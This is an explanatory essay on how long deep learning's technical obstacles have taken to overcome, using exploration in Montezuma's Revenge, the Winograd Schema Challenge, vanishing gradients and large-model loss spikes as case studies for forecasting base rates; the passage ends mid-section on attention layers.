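# How long technical obstacles in deep learning take to solve: historical cases and base rates

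## The question and why forecasters ask it

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems, and its researchers have always kept track, formally or informally, of the technical problems that hold it back. Forecasts of human-level AI often depend on how long those problems will last. In April 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would not be able to do every remote job until around 2045, because it still lacked core abilities. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said AI lacked consistency, long-term planning, and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), but he thought human-level AI could arrive in five to eight years (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*).

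So the two agree that something is missing. Much of their disagreement comes from unstated assumptions about how many years it usually takes to overcome a known obstacle in deep learning.

### What deep learning consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts, called weights or parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a small fixed transformation to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The AI news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes the weights as numerical knobs, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

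At the start the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Training improves it one small step at a time. A program feeds the network some examples, compares the output with the right answer, and boils the error down to a single number, the loss L. It then works out the gradient: for every weight w, how fast the loss would rise if w went up a little. Then it moves each weight the other way:

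new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a constant that sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. A long training run repeats this many times, for all the weights at once. The program computes the gradients from the last layer back to the first, so the correction for a weight in an early layer passes through every later layer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as just this changing of weights.

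A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalled that OpenAI's early model GPT-1 had something like a billion words to train on, whereas training now uses trillions of tokens, far more than any human sees. After this first stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. They then freeze the model's weights and release it. What a user types afterwards affects the answers in that session but doesn't change the weights.

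Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. People compare training runs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Tamay Besiroglu, the other Mechanize founder in the interview with Patel, said compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about one to ten billion times, since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, rose from perhaps 15% to between 65 and 70% in about 15 months. He also called benchmarks imperfect measures and said that computer use still had to become reliable enough to deploy. A rising score is evidence of progress on an obstacle, but scores can rise a lot before anyone would trust the model to do the job.

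### Forecasting from past cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a group of similar past cases. Forecasters call that group the reference class.

Suppose a builder promises a kitchen extension in 12 weeks. The customer could go through the plan and ask whether two weeks is enough for the foundations and four for the walls, or ignore the plan and ask how the builder's last ten extensions went. In this invented example, two of the ten finished on time, five took more than one and a half times as long as planned, and two of those five took more than twice as long. On that record, the new extension has an even chance of being finished within about 18 weeks, a one in five chance of being finished within 12, and a one in five chance of taking more than 24. The customer can estimate these odds without knowing anything about foundations or why the earlier jobs ran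 late.

The plan predictably underestimates the work because it contains only the steps that somebody thought of. Besiroglu made much the same point about reasoning models, the language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Somebody trying to build one in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, trillions of tokens of text, and ways to make the model run fast enough to be worth using. By 2025 these were in place, so reasoning seemed like a small addition to an existing model. A forecaster in 2015 who studied only "reasoning" would have left out most of these requirements.

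Details still matter. If the builder has just doubled the crew, the last ten jobs are a poor guide to the next one. The main objection to using history to forecast AI is similar, because AI research may be about to speed up. Patel's forecasts show how much this argument can change a person's view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automating AI research would fit a great deal of progress into one year. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models' missing learning abilities limit their productivity, so Patel had changed the expected pace of research without dismissing the obstacle.

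Forecasters also have to choose a reference class, and no rule exists for choosing one. The customer could count this builder's kitchens, all kitchens in the town, or every job on houses of that age, and get a different answer each time. The answers vary much more for AI. Erdil observed that extrapolating from the share of the economy that AI has automated so far implies that full automation will take centuries, though Erdil doesn't believe this. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, looks instead at the time since earlier breakthroughs and finds a fair chance of the next one within a few years. Technical obstacles within deep learning are a narrower class than either of these, and a more relevant one when the forecast depends on such an obstacle.

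### The rates forecasters already use

Besiroglu came closest to giving an explicit rate. Besiroglu counted a handful of big new capabilities over about ten years: playing complex games, then sophisticated language, then perhaps abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. That is about one every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu suggested that the capabilities still missing might include coherence over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and a full grasp of images and other media.

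At a rate of one new ability every three years, three more would take nine years, which from April 2025 means 2034. The same record is much less encouraging when measured in compute. Besiroglu thought that perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were feasible before the cost became a sizable share of world output, which is enough for only one more ability if each takes three orders. A few past successes can therefore support a date in the early 2030s or a much later one, depending on whether the forecaster counts in years or in compute.

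"One every three years" also hides a trap. It measures how often the field as a whole clears something, and it doesn't tell anyone how long a given obstacle stood. Suppose five obstacles are open at any one time, and new ones turn up as fast as researchers clear the old. Queueing theory has a simple rule for this, Little's law:

average number open = number cleared per year × average years each one stands

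If five obstacles are open at a time and one is solved every three years, the average obstacle lasts 15 years, compared with six years if only two are open. Someone worried about a particular obstacle needs to know this duration, but can't work it out from a list of breakthroughs without also knowing how many obstacles were open.

Other forecasters reason from gaps between famous models. In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human does by 2032. He argued that seven years is a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also used the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to support a 2028 date for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and took the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as a sign that ideas which look simple afterwards still take a while to work out. This base-rate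 reasoning is better than choosing a year arbitrarily, but every one of those gaps ends in a success, and the time between two product launches may differ from how long any obstacle lasted.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy relied instead on his memory of some 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He told Patel that the remaining problems were surmountable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me." That feeling may be well calibrated, but nobody else can check it or see which cases it is based on.

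A forecast also implies a rate at which obstacles are solved. Suppose three independent obstacles stand between current systems and human-level AI, and there is a 50% chance that all three are solved by the forecaster's date. Each obstacle then needs about a 79% chance of being solved by that date, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5. That is a 79% chance within eight years at the longer end of Hassabis's range, or within twenty years for Erdil's 2045. Neither of them put it this way, and the assumptions are crude (progress on planning would surely help with consistency, for instance). Still, a decent set of past cases could help resolve the disagreement between eight years and twenty.

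### What a fair sample would need

Most of the difficulty in estimating a base rate is in collecting the cases. A good base rate needs a list that somebody made before anyone knew how the obstacles would turn out. A list made from memory is biased because people remember problems for reasons connected with their solutions. An obstacle often becomes famous through the paper that solved it, so the list includes too many successes. But a problem that somebody fixed within six months may never have been given a name, so the list can also miss the quickest cases. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and it is hard to say in advance which is larger.

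The research group AI Impacts (2015) faced a similar selection problem when it studied how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Its list of cases is useful, but the group says it mostly investigated cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the share of jumps on the list can't be taken as the share among technologies in general. A fairer method for deep learning would be to take an old survey article or a published set of open problems and follow up every item, including the dull ones.

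Forecasters also need to agree on when an obstacle starts and ends. Researchers first saw "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things, more than 35 years ago in tiny models, according to Transformer. Patel's complaint that language models don't learn from use dates from 2025. If these count as one obstacle, the wait is over three decades from the first observation but a year and a half from the complaint. Counting rules can change the result even when nobody disputes the measurements. Using the usual assumption of a linear or exponential trend, AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, each equal to ten to a hundred years of ordinary progress. There are no such jumps if a hyperbolic curve is fitted to the same data.

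Unsolved cases also have to be counted. Suppose the builder had two more jobs that were left off the list of ten because they are unfinished, and both have already taken two and a half times as long as planned. Including them means that four of twelve jobs ran past double the planned time, rather than two of ten, so the customer's risk of a very long wait rises from one in five to one in three. An unfinished case gives only a minimum duration, which makes an average hard to compute, but the survival calculations used in medical trials can handle it.

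As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a dataset that meets these conditions for deep learning. The nearest thing may be *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a large collection of open research problems. It labels each problem as open, partially solved, solved, disputed, withdrawn or unassessed, and records the date to which the label applies. The labels repeat what the original source claimed, and a problem labelled "open" may since have been solved. One part of the collection comes from an audit of the 118 open-problem papers that appeared between 2003 and 2026 at the Conference on Learning Theory, a meeting on the mathematics of machine learning. Those papers have almost the ideal form, since in each one an author publishes a question in a known year, before anybody has the answer. But the audit contributed 30 records, 14 open and 16 partially solved, so none of them gives a completed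 duration. A proof can also settle these questions, whereas an obstacle such as unstable training ends only as engineers gradually stop complaining about it.

Benchmarks are the other convenient substitute, because each has a release date and a score that counts as human level, but a model can reach that score while the weakness that prompted the test persists elsewhere. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, showed a plot, running to 2023, in which models took until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks from 1998 and progressively less time on later ones. Some of that acceleration could be a selection effect, because a benchmark released in 2020 can only show up as beaten by 2023 if it took three years or less, and any slower ones from the same year had not yet been beaten.

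That leaves case histories, which someone must reconstruct one at a time from the papers where researchers first described each problem and the papers where they reported overcoming it. Whoever chooses the cases already knows how most of them ended, so hindsight will bias the choice somewhat, which a list of problems made in 2005 or 2015 would have avoided.

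## When an obstacle counts as identified and when it counts as solved

A case history needs a start date and an end date, and most obstacles in deep learning have several possible dates for each. Depending on which defensible dates are used, the obstacle behind one well-known Atari game took anywhere from a little over two years to more than 35 years to solve.

### Where to start and stop the clock

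A forecaster could start counting when:

- somebody notices the symptom and reports that systems fail at something, perhaps without knowing why;
- somebody explains the cause, as researchers did for vanishing gradients (a training signal that fades on its way back through the layers);
- the field treats the problem as a main obstacle, so that it turns up in lists of open problems and researchers call it notorious;
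- somebody publishes a benchmark for it.

These events can come in any order. Sometimes the benchmark comes first and exposes a weakness that nobody was looking for.

Choosing a later starting point shortens the measured duration, but it also changes which obstacles are in the sample. Counting from when someone explains the cause excludes problems that nobody understands, which are probably the hardest. Counting from when a benchmark appears excludes problems that are hard to test. Counting from the first report of a symptom avoids both omissions, but that report can come decades before anyone has enough compute to make much progress on the problem.

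The clock could stop when:

- a method works on a small problem, such as a single game;
- developers use it at frontier scale, in the largest training runs of the day;
- it becomes standard practice, and researchers use it without having to argue for it;
- it works reliably under changed conditions, such as new tasks or added randomness, without fresh tuning each time.

For forecasting, the most useful default is to count an obstacle as identified once someone has publicly described its symptom or cause, and as solved once it no longer limits the leading systems at the time. Success on a toy problem is not enough to count as solved, since many methods that work on toy problems never work on anything else. Requiring complete reliability may be too strict, because a system can be very useful before it is completely reliable.

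An obstacle can also stop attracting attention without being solved. Suppose a delivery robot can't climb stairs. If the building's owner installs a lift, the owner has bypassed the problem, since the robot still can't climb but no longer needs to. If engineers get the robot up shallow steps but not steep ones, they have reduced the problem. If the maker starts selling it for single-storey buildings, or a critic decides that only spiral staircases count, they have redefined the problem. The bypass is enough for a forecast about deliveries to that building, but the problem returns in an old house with no room for a lift.

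### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. The game is part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark from 2013 that tests whether programs can learn to play dozens of Atari games.

In February 2015 the AI company DeepMind published DQN, a deep learning system that reached human level on many of these games. Its network takes the screen as input and estimates how many points will eventually follow each possible action. The agent (the program that plays) normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case it works better. Training adjusts the estimates when the agent scores points.

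Montezuma's Revenge gives players hardly any points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored 50 in tests that began from positions in human games, compared with 25 for random play and 4,182 for a person. Researchers call this a hard-exploration problem. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that occasional random actions are unlikely to find a long, specific path to a reward in a reasonable time. An agent that must choose correctly between two options 20 times in a row will succeed by luck about once in a million attempts, and Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of actions before the first points.

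One remedy is to pay the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. Researchers tried this in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), and still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. A year later Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, blamed the near-zero scores on rare rewards and made the bonus work much better. Ideally the bonus would shrink with each visit to a screen, but in a video game almost no screen repeats exactly, so a plain count is useless. Bellemare and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and then measured how far that probability rises, from ρ to ρ′, after the model sees the screen once more. From this they calculated a "pseudo-count":

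N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 1/10 to 2/11, N is 1, as if the agent had seen that screen once in ten. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which gives 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. With this bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points, well above the average human score of 4,753, but the mean was about 3,700. If the best run is the standard, Bellemare and colleagues explained the obstacle and solved it in the same paper.

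Their explanation may also have been incomplete. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even an agent pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that later agents averaged about 2,500 points with no special exploration method. So DQN probably failed partly because it didn't learn well from the rare successes, which makes the 2016 explanation a less reliable starting date than it seems.

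In October 2018, Burda and colleagues were the first to get the mean score above human level without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Random Network Distillation uses two extra networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the screens the agent has visited. Its error is low on familiar screens and high on new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what happens next can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable. Random Network Distillation avoids this problem because each screen has one fixed right answer. The mean score was 8,152 after nearly two billion frames, or about a year of nonstop play. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first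 level once and scored 17,500.

A month later, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced far higher scores. They suspected that bonus-driven agents lose track of promising places. An agent might explore half of one maze, wander into another, and never go back, because it has already used up the bonuses on the way to the first. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the route to each. It picks a place, returns there by reloading a saved copy of the game, takes random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and counts screens that look alike at that size as the same place. Once the search has found good routes, a neural network learns to imitate them in a version of the game with some randomness.

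Go-Explore's mean score was 35,410 without game-specific information, and 469,209 when its archive could use the explorer's position, room, level and keys. Within days, other researchers objected to the word "solved" because Go-Explore had not been tested with "sticky actions", which a 2017 proposal had added to make the benchmark harder by repeating the player's previous action at random. When Lehman and colleagues retested it with sticky actions, the score of 35,410 fell to 19,540. It recovered to 33,836 after they added sticky actions to the imitation stage, though the search still took place in a game without randomness. In reply to the objection, they asked whether the game was meant to represent the problem of finding a strategy that works in a random world or that of learning in a world that is random from the start. They claimed only the first, and accepted that Random Network Distillation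 still held the record for the second.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) raised the score with sticky actions to 43,791 without using game-specific information. Adding that information raised it to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The version without game-specific information also beat the average human on all eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or still unsolved.

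In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) aimed instead to play many games well. Agent57 learns 32 strategies at once, ranging from mostly seeking novelty to mostly seeking points, and a selection program uses the highest-scoring ones more often. Separate networks handle the novelty bonus and the game's own points, so a large bonus doesn't obscure a small reward. The agent scored only 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge, but it beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Skiing, the last game in which it passed that baseline, took 78 billion frames, or roughly 41 years of continuous play. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that the test conditions were easier and mostly free of randomness.

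### Exploration, or only the game?

Some of this progress did carry over. Ecoffet and colleagues had a simulated robot arm put an object on a chosen shelf and rewarded it only at the end. A standard learning algorithm received no reward in a billion frames, whereas Go-Explore produced controllers that succeeded in 99% of trials. But Go-Explore again relied on reloading saved states, which nobody can do with a physical robot.

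The bonus methods generalized poorly to other games. Random Network Distillation scored −3 on Pitfall!, where an average person gets 6,464, and about an eighth of the human score on Private Eye. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already listed exploration as an open problem and noted that success on Montezuma's Revenge had not led to success on Pitfall!. The most damaging evidence came from *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), which tested several methods with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of play. The newer methods were little or no better than the older ones on Montezuma's Revenge. With settings tuned on that game, they only matched an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions on five of the six hard-exploration games. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from longer training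 and tuning to one game.

Exploration was still an obstacle in 2026. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) says that systematic exploration with rare rewards "remains poorly understood". *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) separates finding a reward from learning to get it again. In DeepSea, a puzzle that requires a longer run of correct moves as its depth increases, A2C, a standard algorithm, found the reward in 12 of 15 runs at depth 14, but its success rate at the end of training was zero. A first success on a small problem can be even weaker evidence of a solution if the system can't repeat it.

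Researchers beat Montezuma's Revenge between 2018 and 2020, but they have only reduced the exploration problem. In some cases they have also bypassed it. By 2018 several groups had matched human experts at the game by showing the agent how a person plays. Learning from human examples probably also explains why rare rewards haven't stopped reinforcement learning from improving language models. A model already trained on a great deal of human text will sometimes produce a good answer, which further training can reward. Human examples help much less when the goal is to do something no human has done.

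### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense, and published a fuller version with two colleagues in 2012. It uses pairs of almost identical sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The program has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. People see at once that the trophy is too large or the suitcase is too small. Changing "large" to "small" flips the answer, so any rule that ignores that word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets exactly half the questions right. Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair of sentences about city councillors and demonstrators.

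Scores on Winograd schemas stayed near chance for about seven years. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on a set of related pronoun questions. The first score better than chance on the original collection, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A language model reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% by November, against about 95% for people. Both were trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on questions similar to those in the test. Most of the gap with human performance closed within months, so a forecaster who extrapolated the early scores would have been far too pessimistic.

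In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) argue that programs passed the test without settling whether they have common sense. The test's designers had assumed that programs would need common sense to work out what the pronouns refer to, as people do. But in 37 of the 273 sentences, ordinary word associations are enough to find the answer. In one about a tree falling through a roof, for example, "repaired" is associated with the roof. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, in which performance dropped significantly after they tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the questions and leaks from the training data. Models that chose the right noun also often couldn't choose the right explanation for it.

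People had doubted that the test measured common sense long before machines passed it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. In 2013 another researcher, Charles Ortiz, suggested making programs explain their answers, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. The survey's conclusion could look like redefinition, because two of the people who wrote it had helped build the test and decided only after machines had passed it that it didn't measure common sense. But a stricter standard deserves more weight when somebody proposed it six or eight years before the result.

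The evidence still doesn't show that the models had no common sense. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar and colleagues studied only systems trained on labelled examples. They also concede that language models would probably cope with Winograd sentences on subjects the collection never covered. Their survey makes a strong case that passing the test doesn't prove common sense, but a weaker case that the models passed by tricks alone. Its examples of everyday failures, such as nonsensical answers from language models, date from around the time ChatGPT appeared. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so those failures don't show whether a lack of common sense still limits the leading systems in late 2026.

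### How far the durations can stretch

In both cases, researchers mastered a narrow task that was supposed to represent a wider problem. How long the obstacle took to solve depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts the task or the wider problem.

| Obstacle | Shortest defensible duration | Longest defensible duration |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Montezuma's Revenge | 2 years 4 months: cause proposed (June 2016) to mean score above the average human's (October 2018) | 6 years 9 months: benchmark published (June 2013) to one agent above human level on all 57 games (March 2020) |
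| Exploration with rare rewards | At least 10 years: cause proposed (2016) to still open (September 2026) | At least 35 years: first proposals to reward curiosity (1991) to still open (September 2026) |
| Resolving Winograd pronouns | 7 years: full proposal (2012) to 89% on one version of the test (June 2019) | 47 years: Winograd's example (1972) to 90.1% on the standard collection (November 2019) |
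| Common sense in language | At least 10 years: full proposal (2012) to still open (2022) | At least 50 years: Winograd's example (1972) to still open (2022) |

The 1991 date comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work on artificial curiosity, which Burda and colleagues cite. It is a fair starting point for the general problem but a harsh one for deep learning, which had far less compute then. Later starting points could make the shortest durations even shorter. Counting from 2018, when a version of the Winograd test joined the GLUE collection of language benchmarks, would give about a year, but the problem is older than that. A stricter human standard would make durations longer. Lehman and colleagues put expert players of Montezuma's Revenge at 34,900 points, and Random Network Distillation scored far below that.

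In the table, the count for each open problem stops at the last date with evidence that it was still open. For common sense, that date is 2022, and somebody may have solved it since.

Every duration in a base rate should therefore state its start date, its end date and the standard for calling the obstacle solved. "Exploration took under four years" is not usable because it omits all three. A usable version is "from DQN's publication in February 2015 to a mean score above the average human's in October 2018, on one game", which lets another forecaster check both dates and reject the standard if it doesn't suit the forecast.

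## Unstable training: vanishing gradients and loss spikes

Vanishing gradients are the standard example of an old obstacle that deep learning overcame. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student, explained the cause in 1991, and one could reasonably date the end of the problem to 1997, 2006, 2012 or 2015. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training, became a well-known problem for large language models in 2022. Developers found a workaround almost immediately but still don't fully understand the spikes.

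### How a gradient vanishes

Each layer multiplies the correction by some factor as it passes back towards the early weights. In the simplest deep network, with one unit per layer, the factor is the unit's weight w times the slope s of the transformation that the unit applies:

gradient at layer 1 = gradient at layer n × (w₂s₂) × (w₃s₃) × … × (wₙsₙ)

Many early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so if all the weights are 1, passing back through 20 layers leaves at most 0.25²⁰ of the gradient, or about 10⁻¹². The weights in the early layers therefore barely change from their random starting values, and the later layers have to train on the output of those layers.

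Large weights cause the opposite problem, exploding gradients. With weights of 8 and a slope of 0.25, each layer multiplies the gradient by a factor of 2, so 20 layers multiply it by about a million, and a single training step can ruin the network. In a very deep network, the factors have to stay very close to 1. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003% of the gradient, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000.

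Vanishing gradients were worst in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Training one on a sequence of 1,000 items is like training a network with 1,000 layers. Because the weights repeat, a large factor at one step rarely offsets a small factor at another.

### The fixes, from 1991 to 2015

Researchers had noticed the problem before anyone explained it. In *Deep Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2020) recalls that the recurrent networks of the 1980s failed to learn deep problems in practice. In an account for Serious Science, he credits Hochreiter's diploma thesis, which he supervised, with identifying and analysing the cause. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis in a journal in 1994. They also showed that the difficulty was partly inherent, because a recurrent network that stores a memory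 robustly against noise will have vanishing gradients as a result.

Schmidhuber's first remedy, also from 1991, was to train a stack of recurrent networks without labelled examples. Each level learned to compress the output of the level below, so higher levels processed shorter sequences. This shortened the path that gradients had to travel but did not change the factors that multiplied them at each step. It worked well only if the sequence was partly predictable.

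Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), published in 1997, dealt with the factor itself. An LSTM has memory cells, and at each step the network adds something to a cell's old value instead of recomputing the value from scratch:

new value = old value + whatever the network chooses to store

In an LSTM cell, the slope of the new value with respect to the old one is exactly 1, so multiplying the slopes over a thousand steps still gives 1. Learned switches called gates control when the network writes to a cell and when it reads from it. In tests on artificial tasks, LSTM learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. But it was designed for sequences and did not help ordinary networks with many stacked layers.

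For those, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced layer-by-layer pretraining in 2006. They trained the first layer to model the data without labels, then trained the second layer on the first one's output, and so on up. They then trained the whole stack on the labelled task. Gradients could still fade in that last stage, but this mattered less because the early layers already did something useful.

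Xavier Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that much of the problem came from the random initial weights. They proposed drawing the weights with a variance of 2/(inputs + outputs), so that signals stay roughly the same size as they pass forward and backward through the network. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would start with weights of typical size 0.1. Good initial weights put the factors near 1 at first but can't keep them there during training.

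The rectified linear unit, which Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted in the same year, replaces the sigmoid with a simpler function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so an active unit doesn't shrink the gradient, whereas a sigmoid shrinks it by at least three quarters. AlexNet used these units in 2012 and won ImageNet, the main image-recognition competition, without any pretraining. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. It corrects the signals at every training step, which good starting weights can't do.

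### The deeper network that did worse

By the end of 2015, better starting weights and normalization had "largely addressed" vanishing and exploding gradients, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Networks with tens of layers could start to learn, but adding more layers still made them worse.

This was odd, because a deeper network should be able to match a shallower one. It could copy the shallow network's layers and have the extra ones pass their input on unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and the 56-layer network had the higher error. It did worse even on the images it had trained on, so the cause wasn't overfitting (memorizing the training examples instead of learning general patterns). On the much larger ImageNet, a plain 34-layer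 network misclassified 28.54% of images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. Training for three times as long didn't help.

Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the block's layers compute. If the block should ideally return x unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which seems easier than learning to copy x through several layers. The slope of the whole block is F′ + 1, so the gradient also has a direct path back through the block.

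With these shortcuts, adding layers started to reduce error. On ImageNet, error fell from 27.88% with 18 layers to 25.03% with 34. A 152-layer network, eight times as deep as the earlier VGG networks, needed less computation than they did, and its five best guesses missed the right label for 4.49% of the validation images. A combination of six residual networks missed it for 3.57% of the test images and won the 2015 competition. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110, while a 110-layer network without shortcuts got more than 60% wrong. A network with 1,202 layers reached almost zero error on its training images but did worse on new images than the 110-layer residual network.

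Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the failure, because the plain networks had batch normalization and the gradients they measured were healthy in size. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason for later work. Residual connections, the most famous cure for vanishing gradients, may therefore have solved a different problem, which other researchers had reported only that year.

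### Six years or twenty-four

Counting from Hochreiter's thesis, the end dates give these durations:

| End date | Years since 1991 | Standard for "solved" |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 6 | A recurrent network learns across more than 1,000 steps in artificial tasks |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining (2006) | 15 | Deep networks learn useful things if they have an extra training stage |
| AlexNet (2012) | 21 | A deep network without pretraining wins the leading image competition |
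| Batch normalization and residual networks (2015) | 24 | Depth no longer limits the leading image systems |

Starting from the 1994 paper would take three years off each.

If "solved" means that an obstacle no longer limits the leading systems, 24 years is the best figure for image recognition. 2012, the year of AlexNet, is probably too early an end date, because engineers were still designing their best systems around the problem two years later. GoogLeNet, one of the best image networks of 2014, had extra classifiers attached to its middle layers. He et al. describe these classifiers as a measure against vanishing and exploding gradients.

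Six years is too short an estimate for the field as a whole, because the solution took much longer to reach networks with many stacked layers. The LSTM cell and the residual block both add the old value to something new, so the gradient along the direct path is 1. Highway networks, which appeared in 2015 just before residual networks, used gated shortcuts, and Kaiming He and colleagues trace those gates back to the 1997 LSTM paper. The central idea thus took 18 years to spread from sequences to stacked layers, partly because computers were too slow for very deep networks to be of much use.

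The base rate also depends on how many obstacles these events count as. They could be one obstacle that lasted 24 years, or three that lasted about ten years on average: memory in recurrent networks (6 years), fading gradients in stacked layers (24 years), and the failure of very deep plain networks (about a year).

### Loss spikes and the 2022 training runs

Most language models today are transformers, which have residual connections and some form of normalization throughout. These keep the gradients usable in an ordinary training step, but in 2022 reports of two very large runs showed that they don't guarantee a run lasting months will stay stable.

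Google's 540-billion-weight model PaLM had about 20 loss spikes during training. Each time, according to *COPUS* (2026), the team restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that the spikes occurred despite gradient clipping, the usual defence against exploding gradients, which scales down any gradient above a fixed size.

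Meta's OPT-175B is the better documented of the two, because its developers also released the logbook. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that when the loss diverged, they could usually recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model. Among the other changes they tried, lowering the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early in the run, but switching to a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) stopped progress, so they switched back. They had already dropped parts of their training data because these caused gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

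Most of OPT's recorded restarts had nothing to do with unstable training, although people sometimes cite the number of restarts as evidence of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months to hardware failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) likewise attributes more than 40 interruptions within two weeks to hardware, infrastructure and other outside causes.

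### Attention scores as one cause

An attention layer lets a model draw on any part of its input. For each token, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each available token. To score a pair, the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that sum to 1, and the layer mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.

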